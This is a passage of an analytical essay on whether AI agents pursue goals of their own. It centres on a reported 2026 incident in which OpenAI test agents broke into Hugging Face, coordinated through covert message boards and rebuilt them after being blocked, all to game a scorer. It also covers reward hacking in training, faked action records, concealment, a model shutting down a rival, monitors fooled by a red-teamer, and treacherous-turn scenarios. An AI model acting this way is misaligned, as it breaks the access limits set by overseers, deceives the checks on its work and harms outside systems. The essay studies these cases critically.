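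METR's findings support Hobbhahn's view. METR found agents that often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, which counts against the idea, still plausible in July, that the agents didn't understand what they were doing. Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Others stopped short of particular steps; when an agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. But such scruples rarely changed much, and METR found no case in which an agent alerted a human.

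To learn why agents joined, METR also had an AI model tag every motive that appeared in the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could be tagged with several motives.

| Motive in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
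| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60 agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' runs. Many agents had already concluded that their task had no answer and were trying to find out how their work would be marked, so the popular account, in which the AI broke in to steal the answer key, is slightly inaccurate.

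I put limited weight on the exact figures, and so does METR. It had no time to check the tags closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the tagging, had taken part in the attack.

The agents' response to being blocked is better evidence. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package store. It closed the hole they had used and moved to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped their notes. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July the agents had built a new message board in a different way, and they soon had a new route to the internet. This resembles MIRI's example of goal-oriented behaviour, a chess program that always finds another plan. However, OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board was in use, so the model may have learned to look for one. That would make the recovery less inventive, but the agents were still working towards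 the same end.

### Where a goal like this comes from

OpenAI reviewed its training records to find out how the models had come to behave like this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social network that had no option to set the time. It searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time directly, and also received a reward.

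This is reward hacking, but the reports also show that rewarding the behaviour makes it more likely later, in new settings, which the boat in OpenAI's 2016 racing game couldn't show. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. The training rewarded passing, sometimes when the agent had broken the rules, so the model learned to put passing ahead of the rules in other settings too, though nobody intended to teach it that.

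Alexander had described this process in general terms on Astral Codex Ten. A language model first learns to predict text, and companies then train it on tasks that it can succeed or fail at. He thinks this second stage gives the system goals at several levels: to succeed at the task in front of it, to repeat the kinds of action that brought success before, and to gain abilities that would make it more successful in general. The July record contains examples of all three. Of the 100 agents, 66 had a general interest in credentials and infrastructure, which fits the goal of gaining abilities rather well.

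It's hard to call the agents' goal their own, because it came from the scoring of the test they were given. Their instructions were to get the flag through a specified flaw, but the scoring rewarded them for handing in a flag that passed. When the two goals conflicted, the agents pursued the passing score. In a summary published on the same day as its technical report, OpenAI describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Although that wording might suggest a goal nobody assigned, everything OpenAI goes on to list, such as the unauthorised messages and the access to outside systems, is a means to passing the test.

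A goal that came from training can still be the system's own, since every goal comes from somewhere. If a child whose parents pay her to practise the piano still plays as an adult, with no pay and no audience, the playing has become her own. Similarly, an AI system might try to pass tests even when nobody is marking them, or keep breaking rules to get results when the rules are clear and the results don't matter much.

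On that test the evidence is mixed. The same conduct appeared in tasks as different as hacking, filling in a spreadsheet and posting on a social network, which suggests that the model brought the disposition to them, but all of these tasks were scored. OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its commercial products use, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company has an obvious interest in that result and calls part of this work preliminary. If the result holds up, the drive to pass by any means depends heavily on the setting, and is more like a habit picked up in a competitive workplace than a lifelong ambition.

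Alexander gives an example of a trained behaviour that did continue after the reward for it had stopped. During about 5 per cent of unrelated queries, GPT-5.1 would silently open a calculator and add one and one, apparently because training had rewarded it for using the calculator. No user wanted this. Most people would call it a tic and not a goal, but I don't know of a sharp line between the two, and a tic that involved planning and continued despite obstacles would start to look like a goal.

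### An accident, or somebody's fault?

In August, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, published an essay that treats the attack as a "normal accident". The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems have so many closely interacting parts that small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anybody can step in. Good management makes such accidents rarer but can't rule them out, so it is a mistake to look for a single culprit when one happens.

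The essay's main comparison is with the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Nobody had intended the damage, and it led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team. The Foundation for American Innovation hopes the 2026 break-ins will lead to something similar.

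Much of what happened in July fits Perrow's account. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. If any one of these had been missing, the attack might not have happened. But "rare" is doubtful, because agents had been building message boards since May, and METR notes reports of the same habit in other companies' agents. The comparison with Morris's worm is also weaker than it looks, because Morris had written every method of spreading that the worm had. OpenAI's agents found their own methods, tested them and dropped the ones that failed, with a consistent idea of what success would be.

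A normal accident can still involve agents, because Perrow's theory is about whole systems, and a system can have agents among its parts. The human operators at Three Mile Island had goals, for example. Calling the attack a normal accident is one way to explain why it happened, but it leaves open what kind of thing the AI agents were.

Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, blames the company for the incident. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, where she works, she says OpenAI neglected basic engineering that "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She also says it suits OpenAI to present its models as having autonomy or intent, because this excuses the company and makes the product sound unstoppable.

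The evidence for negligence is strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. On 8 May, an agent tried to get round the block on internet access. On 26 June, agents took over the package store, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, and it restarted the tests two days later. A monitoring tool had detected suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to ExploitGym, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that the test seemed neither well isolated nor well monitored. Even Woodward, who saw nothing rogue in the episode, said it was probably "slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far.

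I think Khlaaf is largely right about prevention. A sandbox without any path to the outside would have kept Hugging Face safe. But her claim about intent needs a separate argument, because poor containment explains how the agents could get out, not why hundreds of them did. If a farmer leaves a gate open and his bull gores a walker, the farmer is to blame because a bull, unlike a hay bale, can wander out and hurt someone on its own.

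So blaming the containment is compatible with describing the system as an agent. If anything, the agent framing makes the company's position worse, since a developer that expects its system to try to escape has more reason to secure it. Hobbhahn holds both views, and says of the companies that build AI, "You have to be able to contain it." Casey Newton also holds both, arguing in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that AI labs are responsible for what their models do and that the labs still don't fully control them.

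Khlaaf's worry about excuses is still fair. A press release about models that "went rogue" can easily draw attention away from the on-call decision of 27 June, which is a reason to watch how companies use the word "rogue".

Most of this is compatible with the normal-technology framing. Narayanan and Kapoor expected accidents at firms that cut corners, and a quick shutdown for any system that behaved like their thieving robot. OpenAI did stop all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but that was eleven weeks after the attempt of 8 May. The restart on 7 July is a bigger problem for their view. They had argued that companies don't keep trusting a system that has already failed with less at stake, but OpenAI more or less kept trusting this one.

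### Reading motives into transcripts

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, would dismiss much of the evidence that the agents had goals. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that runs in a loop. It prompts a language model for the next step, carries out that step, and repeats. The sinister quotations come from text that the model writes before it gives an answer. Newport distrusts that text for two reasons. Studies have found that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. And when a prompt mentions that the model is an AI, the model becomes more likely to write in the style of stories about AI running amok, because its training data contains so many of them. He thinks the models were probably explaining their outputs after the fact with "well-worn tropes".

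His first version wrongly described the swarm as a standard arrangement in which one program assigns parts of a job to others. After reading METR's report, he added a correction on 1 September saying that hundreds of separate agents had been running at once. The correction doesn't affect his point about transcripts, which is a good one, and it applies at least partly to METR's table of motives.

But much of the case for goal pursuit rests on what the agents did rather than what they wrote about themselves. The board filled up with the tasks that no model had solved, and agents were more likely to take part the longer OpenAI let them work. At least 96 transcripts contain faked records of actions, all of them small trials. The agents' mistake about the scorer is even stronger evidence. They already held flags that would have passed, yet they spent days on elaborate projects that make sense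 only if they falsely believed those flags would fail. A reader made a related point in a comment on Newport's essay. If you say that the agents had a goal and a belief about the scorer, you can predict that they wouldn't have done most of what they did without the belief, and OpenAI could test that prediction.

The agents' reasoning also looks unlike science fiction about runaway machines, in which the machine tends to think about people, whom it wants to escape, fool or kill. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans. The agents wrote about scorers, flags and duplicated effort. They certainly borrowed some of their vocabulary. One agent asked another to accept "permadeath", a word from video games. But we can't conclude from borrowed words that the purpose is borrowed too. And as Newton points out in Platformer, if a model does pick up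 bad conduct from stories, the company it hacks is no better off.

Part of Newport's objection doesn't apply to an earlier case at Anthropic. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that Claude Mythos found the answer key to a test while exploring a misconfigured machine. Anthropic was trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, separately from anything the model writes, and the translation showed Mythos working out how to hide what it had done. Such a tool may add details of its own, so this isn't proof, but it makes it less likely that concealment appears only in the written reasoning.

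Newport's claim that a long chain of prompts tends to garble the original aim is better supported. Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. The agent that handed out hundreds of assignments hoped that Hugging Face might be hosting the ExploitGym targets, and METR couldn't work out why it thought so. The agents kept the aim of fooling the scorer for days, but their plans for achieving it were often very poor.

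### Goals that no test had set

The hardest behaviour to judge is the help that agents gave each other. Each agent had its own task, which didn't require helping another agent to pass. Yet agents shared discoveries, left notes for their successors and volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs. In one of these experiments, an agent set up an automatic signal to tell the others about the scorer after its own run had finished, when it could no longer benefit. Another agent had most of its computing budget left when the others pressed it to end its run early for an experiment. It wrote "Sacrifice rational" after concluding that its own prospects might already be close to nothing.

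By the definition used so far, that looks like an unassigned goal, though several explanations would make it less striking. Many of the volunteers thought they would fail anyway, because they believed the scorer would penalize their earlier cheating. Some may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. OpenAI had also trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool, and the company thinks this training carried over to unofficial channels.

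The last explanation is too broad. If every disposition that comes from training counts as assigned by the developer, then by definition no AI system could have an unassigned goal. A better test is whether the developer meant to instil the goal. OpenAI wanted agents that cooperate on a shared job, but it did not want them to help strangers cheat on separate exams. I'd put the behaviour between the two grades, though cautiously, because the reasons for it come almost entirely from the written text that Newport warns about.

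Two other episodes might show AI agents pursuing goals of their own. Newton relays a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's internal constraints. Reuters's sources are anonymous, and it couldn't connect the notes to the July attack. The notes could have been an early form of the message board, where agents routinely passed on tips that helped with the test. In the other episode, a Claude model posted details of its escape from a test environment on public websites. Alexander quotes a description of this as an "unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success", and says he isn't sure what is going on. The posts didn't help the model escape, since it already had, but it may have read a request for proof into its instructions.

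| Episode | What the act served | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Passing ExploitGym | Unauthorised means | Agents carrying on after their own tests had ended |
| Agents helping each other at their own cost | Other agents' tests | Between the two | The same help from models without training in teamwork |
| Takeover of part of OpenAI's research systems | Probably a test score | Unauthorised means, provisionally | A use for the access that had nothing to do with the test |
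| Anthropic's three breaches | A capture-the-flag exercise | Error or unauthorised means | Proof that the models did or didn't know the targets were real |
| Claude's posts about its escape | Showing that it had succeeded | Possibly an unassigned goal | Instructions that asked for proof |

None of this looks much like a creature fighting to survive. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent decided to wait in case the service came back, and another told the board that its line of work was dead. Others had ended their own runs on purpose. The group outlasted its members, because agents passed work to one another and those running on 19 July could pick up keys that earlier agents had left. But the group, too, was working for a better exam mark. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot, and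 might be the last one we get. A person can agree with that without thinking that the agents had any goal beyond passing the exam, since that goal was enough to lead them to break into another company's servers.

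## Did the mind-like framings predict such harms by 2026?

Writers who see AI as an agent or a new species mostly did not predict such harms by 2026. They either put the serious harms in 2027 or later or gave no date. They expected AI systems to cheat, flatter and cover up mistakes in the meantime, but so did people who see AI as a normal technology. A 2026 without serious harm from an AI system pursuing a goal nobody gave it was therefore about as likely on one view as on the other. But anyone who explains the lack of harm by saying that a threshold or date is still ahead has to accept that a continued lack of harm after that point would count against their view.

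### Why a weak system might do little harm

Suppose a bank clerk wants to empty the vault. If he doesn't know the combination, the bank loses nothing. If he learns half of it, he may still stay honest for years, because he would lose his job if he tried and failed. An auditor who looked only at the bank's losses would learn very little about him.

The capability-threshold reply makes both points about AI. A weak system can't do serious damage even if it tries, and a system that can foresee failure has a reason not to try. Let s be the chance that a forbidden act succeeds, G the amount the system would gain, and L the amount it would lose if people caught it and retrained it or switched it off. The act is worth attempting only if

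s × G > (1 − s) × L, which is the same as s > L / (G + L).

If the system would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, it needs a better than 90 per cent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. Any chance is enough if it would lose nothing.

The case where L is zero matters a good deal for 2026. A system has something to lose only if its goal extends beyond its current task. OpenAI's agents in July were each working on a single test, and many had concluded that they would fail it anyway, so they had almost nothing to lose by breaking the rules. The threshold reply therefore implies that weak systems with short-term goals will misbehave often and clumsily, without doing much damage, while any with long-term goals will hold back until their chances improve.

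The reply that AI systems were still too weak explains the absence of disasters much better than it would explain an absence of small harms. That fits the record, which contains many small harms and no disaster. But anyone can say after a quiet year that the systems must have been too weak, so supporting this reply also requires a measure of their capability that doesn't depend on counting harms.

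### What METR found inside four companies

METR tried to supply one. In February and March 2026 it examined the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had in internal use, and in May it published the results as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies let METR read the models' raw reasoning and gave it private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR wanted to know whether the agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and how hard it would be to stop one. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

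Means covers the harmful actions agents were able to take. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if success was easy to check. In one benchmark, they rebuilt complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents did much worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an opponent, which are the skills a lasting rogue deployment would need most.

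Drawing partly on the 44 incidents in its catalogue, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) describes an experiment that falls under the exception for artificial scenarios. Several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival. The new-species framing would lead us to expect this sort of behaviour. The result shows what the model will do in a contest, but because the experimenters set up the competition, it doesn't show whether the model would start one.

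Opportunity depends on the safeguards. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so the companies had a good chance of spotting a plot by reading that reasoning. The monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's.

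METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

That answer supports the threshold reply more for some harms than for others. AI systems in early 2026 were not yet capable of harms that require long concealment or a fight for survival, so the absence of those harms is almost no evidence of what the systems would do if they could. Most of the harms specific to the new-species framing are of this kind. Small unauthorised actions were already possible, and a complete lack of them would have been some evidence against the agent framing, but many occurred.

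METR calls the exercise a pilot and discloses several weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could redact or anonymise private information, and METR noted a redaction only when it thought it mattered a lot to its conclusions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. These concessions probably made the report more favourable to the companies than a fully independent one. They are less likely to have hidden a robust rogue deployment, since METR had tested the models itself.

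METR also predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust in the coming months. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. OpenAI had started the test runs on purpose, so it wasn't quite a rogue deployment, but nobody had permitted the message board or the attack. The agents rebuilt their board after OpenAI wiped it, then lost their access to Hugging Face within days of breaking in. That looks a little more robust than what METR had described in the spring, but still far from robust.

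METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By 20 November it had published several narrower pieces of work but no repeat. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's own account. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it studied how far AI was speeding up research at one company. So the best public measurement of the threshold dates from before the July attack. Newer measurements may also be less clear, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

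The developers themselves rely on a version of the threshold reply. The first claim in the safety case of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Anthropic lists as one limitation that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. According to ITmedia, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk in the report from "very low" to "low".

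### The calendar in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave the most detailed dates. When their scenario came out in April 2025, Scott Alexander summarised the dates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that 2025 and 2026 "will see gradually improving AI agents". In 2027 those agents would become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and superintelligence would follow by early 2028.

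| Date in the scenario | What the AI systems can do | How they misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | Handle errands and some coding, unreliably | They bungle tasks, sometimes hilariously |
| Late 2025 | Help with AI research; hack well | Agent-1 flatters researchers, and lies in a few rigged demonstrations |
| 2026 | Speed up progress on algorithms by half; take over some junior programming work | No harm that an AI system starts by itself |
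| January 2027 | Agent-2 might survive and copy itself if it escaped | Nobody knows whether it would want to |
| April 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | It covers up failures and, early in training, sometimes invents data |
| Later in 2027 | Agent-4 does the company's AI research | It works against the company while seeming to comply |

Kokotajlo and colleagues also forecast directly that in real use in late 2025 "there are no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024", when Google's Gemini chatbot told a user to die. In their scenario for 2026, the public's biggest worry is its jobs, while the company worries about Chinese spies. They compare the AI of that year to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

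Someone who trusted this timeline would have expected few such harms in 2026. If the timeline was wrong about that year, it predicted too few. The attack on Hugging Face happened six months before the scenario has OpenBrain's safety team first worry about a model surviving outside the company.

The scenario was more accurate about motive than timing. In its April 2027, Agent-3 "is not adversarial", but it tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain instead of what is good. The July agents were similarly trying to look good to an automated scorer, though it wasn't running. This forecast deserves only modest credit, because reward hacking had been familiar since OpenAI's boat-race example and the rival camp also expected more of it.

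The scenario was also only one of many possible paths. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the key developments, but each thought strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) would more likely than not come after 2027. By strong AGI they mean systems that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033.

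In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If everything in the scenario slipped at that rate from April 2025, the events of January 2027 would happen around December 2027, and those of April 2027 around May 2028. 2026 would then correspond to an even earlier point in the scenario than its date suggests.

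The 65 per cent figure averages over some large differences. One of the graders later wrote on Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario. The lowest grades were for uplift, or how much AI speeds up the people who use it. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Those grades therefore partly reflect a bad starting estimate and arguably make progress during the year look slower than it was.

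By the autumn there were signs that the gap had closed. METR's November assessment, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this puts the real world several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

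His comparison needs some adjustment, because the scenario's speed-up figures cover only progress on algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues take to be about half of all AI progress. If the other half, computing power, kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have had to improve 2.8 times as fast to produce an overall figure of 1.9 (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9). If AI was responsible for only half of the gain, it would have sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.9. In the scenario, the factor is 2 for the latest version of Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2, both in January 2027. So Anthropic may have been on the scenario's schedule or a little ahead, if benchmark scores are a fair measure of research progress. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

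Even on the faster reading, no AI system in the scenario works against its makers until well into 2027. AI Futures Project gave a wider range in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It expected a loop of self-improvement to begin "sometime in the next 2 - 10 years", which means 2027 at the earliest.

Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to grade because they give no date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that some outcomes are much easier to predict than their timing, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will end up. They are confident about what a superintelligence would do, but not about when someone will build one. The scarcity of such harms through 2026 therefore neither refutes their forecast nor supports it.

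### What both camps expected

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that organisations would continue to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because of safety rules. They did not predict that AI would behave well. They noted in April 2025 that leading models had already shown some deception, and called it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argued that developers would deal with it as they do other faults, and would have an advantage over a deceptive system because they can examine its internals and use other AI systems to help catch it.

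Besides self-improving AI, they name another development that would count against the normal-technology view. If strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, the view would have failed, or at least stopped being useful. They also recommend watching the speed of adoption, because very fast adoption in important tasks could leave regulators no time to react. None of these tests involves counting incidents of AI systems misbehaving.

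In November 2025 the two camps published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It came out of a workshop that July, where Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for near-term disagreements that each side held strongly and were surprised to find none. All the co-authors, including Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland, agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. They expect the world in early 2029 will probably still look basically as it does today.

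Both sides also wrote that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Neither side would be very surprised if an AI system in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. It might get lost in the airline's website, fail to make the booking, and then lie about having made it. So examples of AI systems failing at a task and hiding the failure will be easy to find, but they won't help decide between the two views.

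This is why the likelihood ratio of a 2026 without serious harm from AI systems' own goals is close to 1. Suppose Kokotajlo and colleagues would have given a 5 per cent chance that an AI pursuing a goal nobody gave it would cause serious harm by the end of the year, and Narayanan and Kapoor 1 per cent. Both numbers are invented, but neither group wrote anything to suggest a high probability. The ratio is then 95/99, or about 0.96, and someone who gave the two views equal odds at the start would now give the agent framing 49 per cent. El Louadi's update toward scepticism would need a much larger gap between the two forecasts.

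The agreement does not commit MIRI or Jack Clark, who did not sign it. Lifland and his colleagues added in a footnote that AI may stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. The signatories also forecast that AI before strong AGI would mostly function as a tool, unable to operate autonomously for long periods. That forecast looked doubtful within a year, because by July 2026 a swarm of agents was keeping up an unauthorised project for days. This is a problem for both camps, but a bigger one for those who think the tool description will hold for decades.

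### Good behaviour that means nothing

The reply so far has been that the harms weren't due yet. A more radical version is that we could learn nothing from good behaviour even if the systems were nearly ready to do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. A system with bad goals that understands its position will cooperate while it is weak, because misbehaving would only get it corrected, and will turn on people once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom imagines a long period in which smarter systems really do cause fewer accidents, so everyone concludes that smarter means safer, and all the evidence fits that conclusion until the turn.

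The treacherous turn can also happen without deception. Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which works better. Its goal stays the same throughout, and the harmful method just wasn't available earlier.

Both versions make past behaviour a poor guide to the future, but only the plotting version needs a system that can hide its plans. METR found that the systems of early 2026 were weak at stealth and had to reason in readable text to do anything difficult, which is some evidence that they couldn't hide plans very well. The written reasoning isn't a perfect record, as Newport points out, but a long, complicated plot would be hard to carry out without leaving some trace in it.

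Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that it matters whether humans can read a model's reasoning. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in English by April 2027 and use strings of numbers that humans can't read. They say that if the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story becomes more optimistic. Good behaviour would therefore be more reassuring if researchers could see that the models still reasoned this way.

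### When silence starts to count

Critics can fairly complain that this reasoning seems to fit any outcome, because an AI system that behaves badly is called misaligned and one that behaves well is said to be waiting for its chance. Bareis and colleagues made a similar complaint when they called the futures in the existential-risk literature impossible to prove or disprove.

The complaint would be fair against someone who never says when serious harm should appear. But once a person commits to a threshold, the absence of recorded harm counts more against the agent framing as it becomes more likely that the threshold has been passed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the agent framing is right, the chance of serious harm on the public record is 1 per cent before the threshold and 80 per cent within a few years after it. Suppose also that if the normal-technology framing is right,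 the chance is 1 per cent throughout.

| Chance that systems passed the threshold long enough ago | Chance of recorded harm under the agent framing | Likelihood ratio if there is none | Belief in the agent framing, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.96 | 49% |
| 50% | 41% | 0.60 | 38% |
| 90% | 72% | 0.28 | 22% |

For someone who places the threshold at strong AGI and expects it around 2033, 2026 belongs near the top row. For the same person, 2040 would not belong there if strong AGI had arrived on schedule and no such harms had occurred. Someone who places the threshold at superintelligence might stay in the top row much longer, but would be making no claim about the systems people use now.

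Forecasters can also move their thresholds, and if they push a date back by a year every year, it never arrives. The medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen moved two to four years later within about seven months of publication. They published both sets of numbers and graded themselves in public, as honest forecasters do, but critics can fairly keep track of the delays. The normal-technology camp needs scrutiny for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and people who hold a view with a timescale of decades can also see many surprising years before they have to give it up.

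Some thresholds may already be close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is different from strong AGI, but people who expect goal-driven harm soon after AI begins to automate AI research should now be moving to lower rows of the table. If no such harm occurs by the end of 2028, that would count against their view much more than its absence through 2026 did.

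The plotting version of the treacherous turn can also be tested in a way that doesn't depend on dates. Its strongest form is that today's systems already have hostile long-term goals and are hiding them well. Such systems should look better behaved than others, because every visible offence invites the correction they want to avoid. But by late 2026 there had been a lot of visible, clumsy misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents discussed their plans on a message board that investigators could later read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models, including one from January that Anthropic found only in August. None of this helped a secret long-term plan, and the July attack led OpenAI to stop using the model responsible.

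Suppose this much visible misbehaviour had a 10 per cent chance under the hidden-plotter version (the treacherous turn) and a 70 per cent chance under a version with short-sighted agents chasing test scores. The record would then favour the short-sighted agents by seven to one. Both are versions of the agent framing, so the comparison doesn't help the normal-technology view. The treacherous turn predicts little visible misbehaviour, so it can explain a quiet record, but the misbehaviour seen that year counts against it.

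The plotting version is still tenable in a weaker form, in which clumsy systems come first and careful ones later, as MIRI's essay predicted. On this version, the worrying sign would be visible misbehaviour fading as systems improve, but successful training would look the same. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 fabricates less and less data as its honesty training goes on, and nobody at OpenBrain can tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

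Developers may be able to tell whether training has reduced misbehaviour or only hidden it, if they measure a system's ability to deceive separately from how often they catch it deceiving. METR's tests of stealth are a start. If misbehaviour declines while agents are still bad at hiding things from testers, the training has probably worked. The same decline is much weaker evidence if it comes just as agents become good at hiding things.

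## Would harms of this kind have been noticed and made public?

The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the example to ask what a catch is evidence for. Smaller fish would slip through the mesh, so the catch would look the same whether the sea had many of them or none, and it gives no evidence either way. If the mesh were much finer, the same catch would be strong evidence that small fish are rare or absent.

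In the detection reply, this point is applied to AI incidents, and it is largely right for small and medium harms in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, developers' agents had already broken into several outside systems, and the public knew of none of these break-ins. The reply is much weaker for a disaster, which would be hard to miss.

### Months late

| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
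|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model's, found after the other three | January | August | August or later |
| Claude models', at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| A Gemini model's | May | By September | September |
| An OpenAI agent's, at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 10 September, when it told the government | Late September |
| OpenAI agents', at Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | After an alert on 19 July | Within days; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

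A list of break-ins by AI agents acting without permission, compiled on 30 June 2026, would have included none of the cases from January, April, May and June. A writer could have cited that list in good faith as evidence that such break-ins don't happen.

Anthropic's delay was mostly because nobody had looked. It began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and had identified all three cases by the next day, although the earliest of them dated from April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The January case turned up only in August, after Anthropic had published the results of that search.

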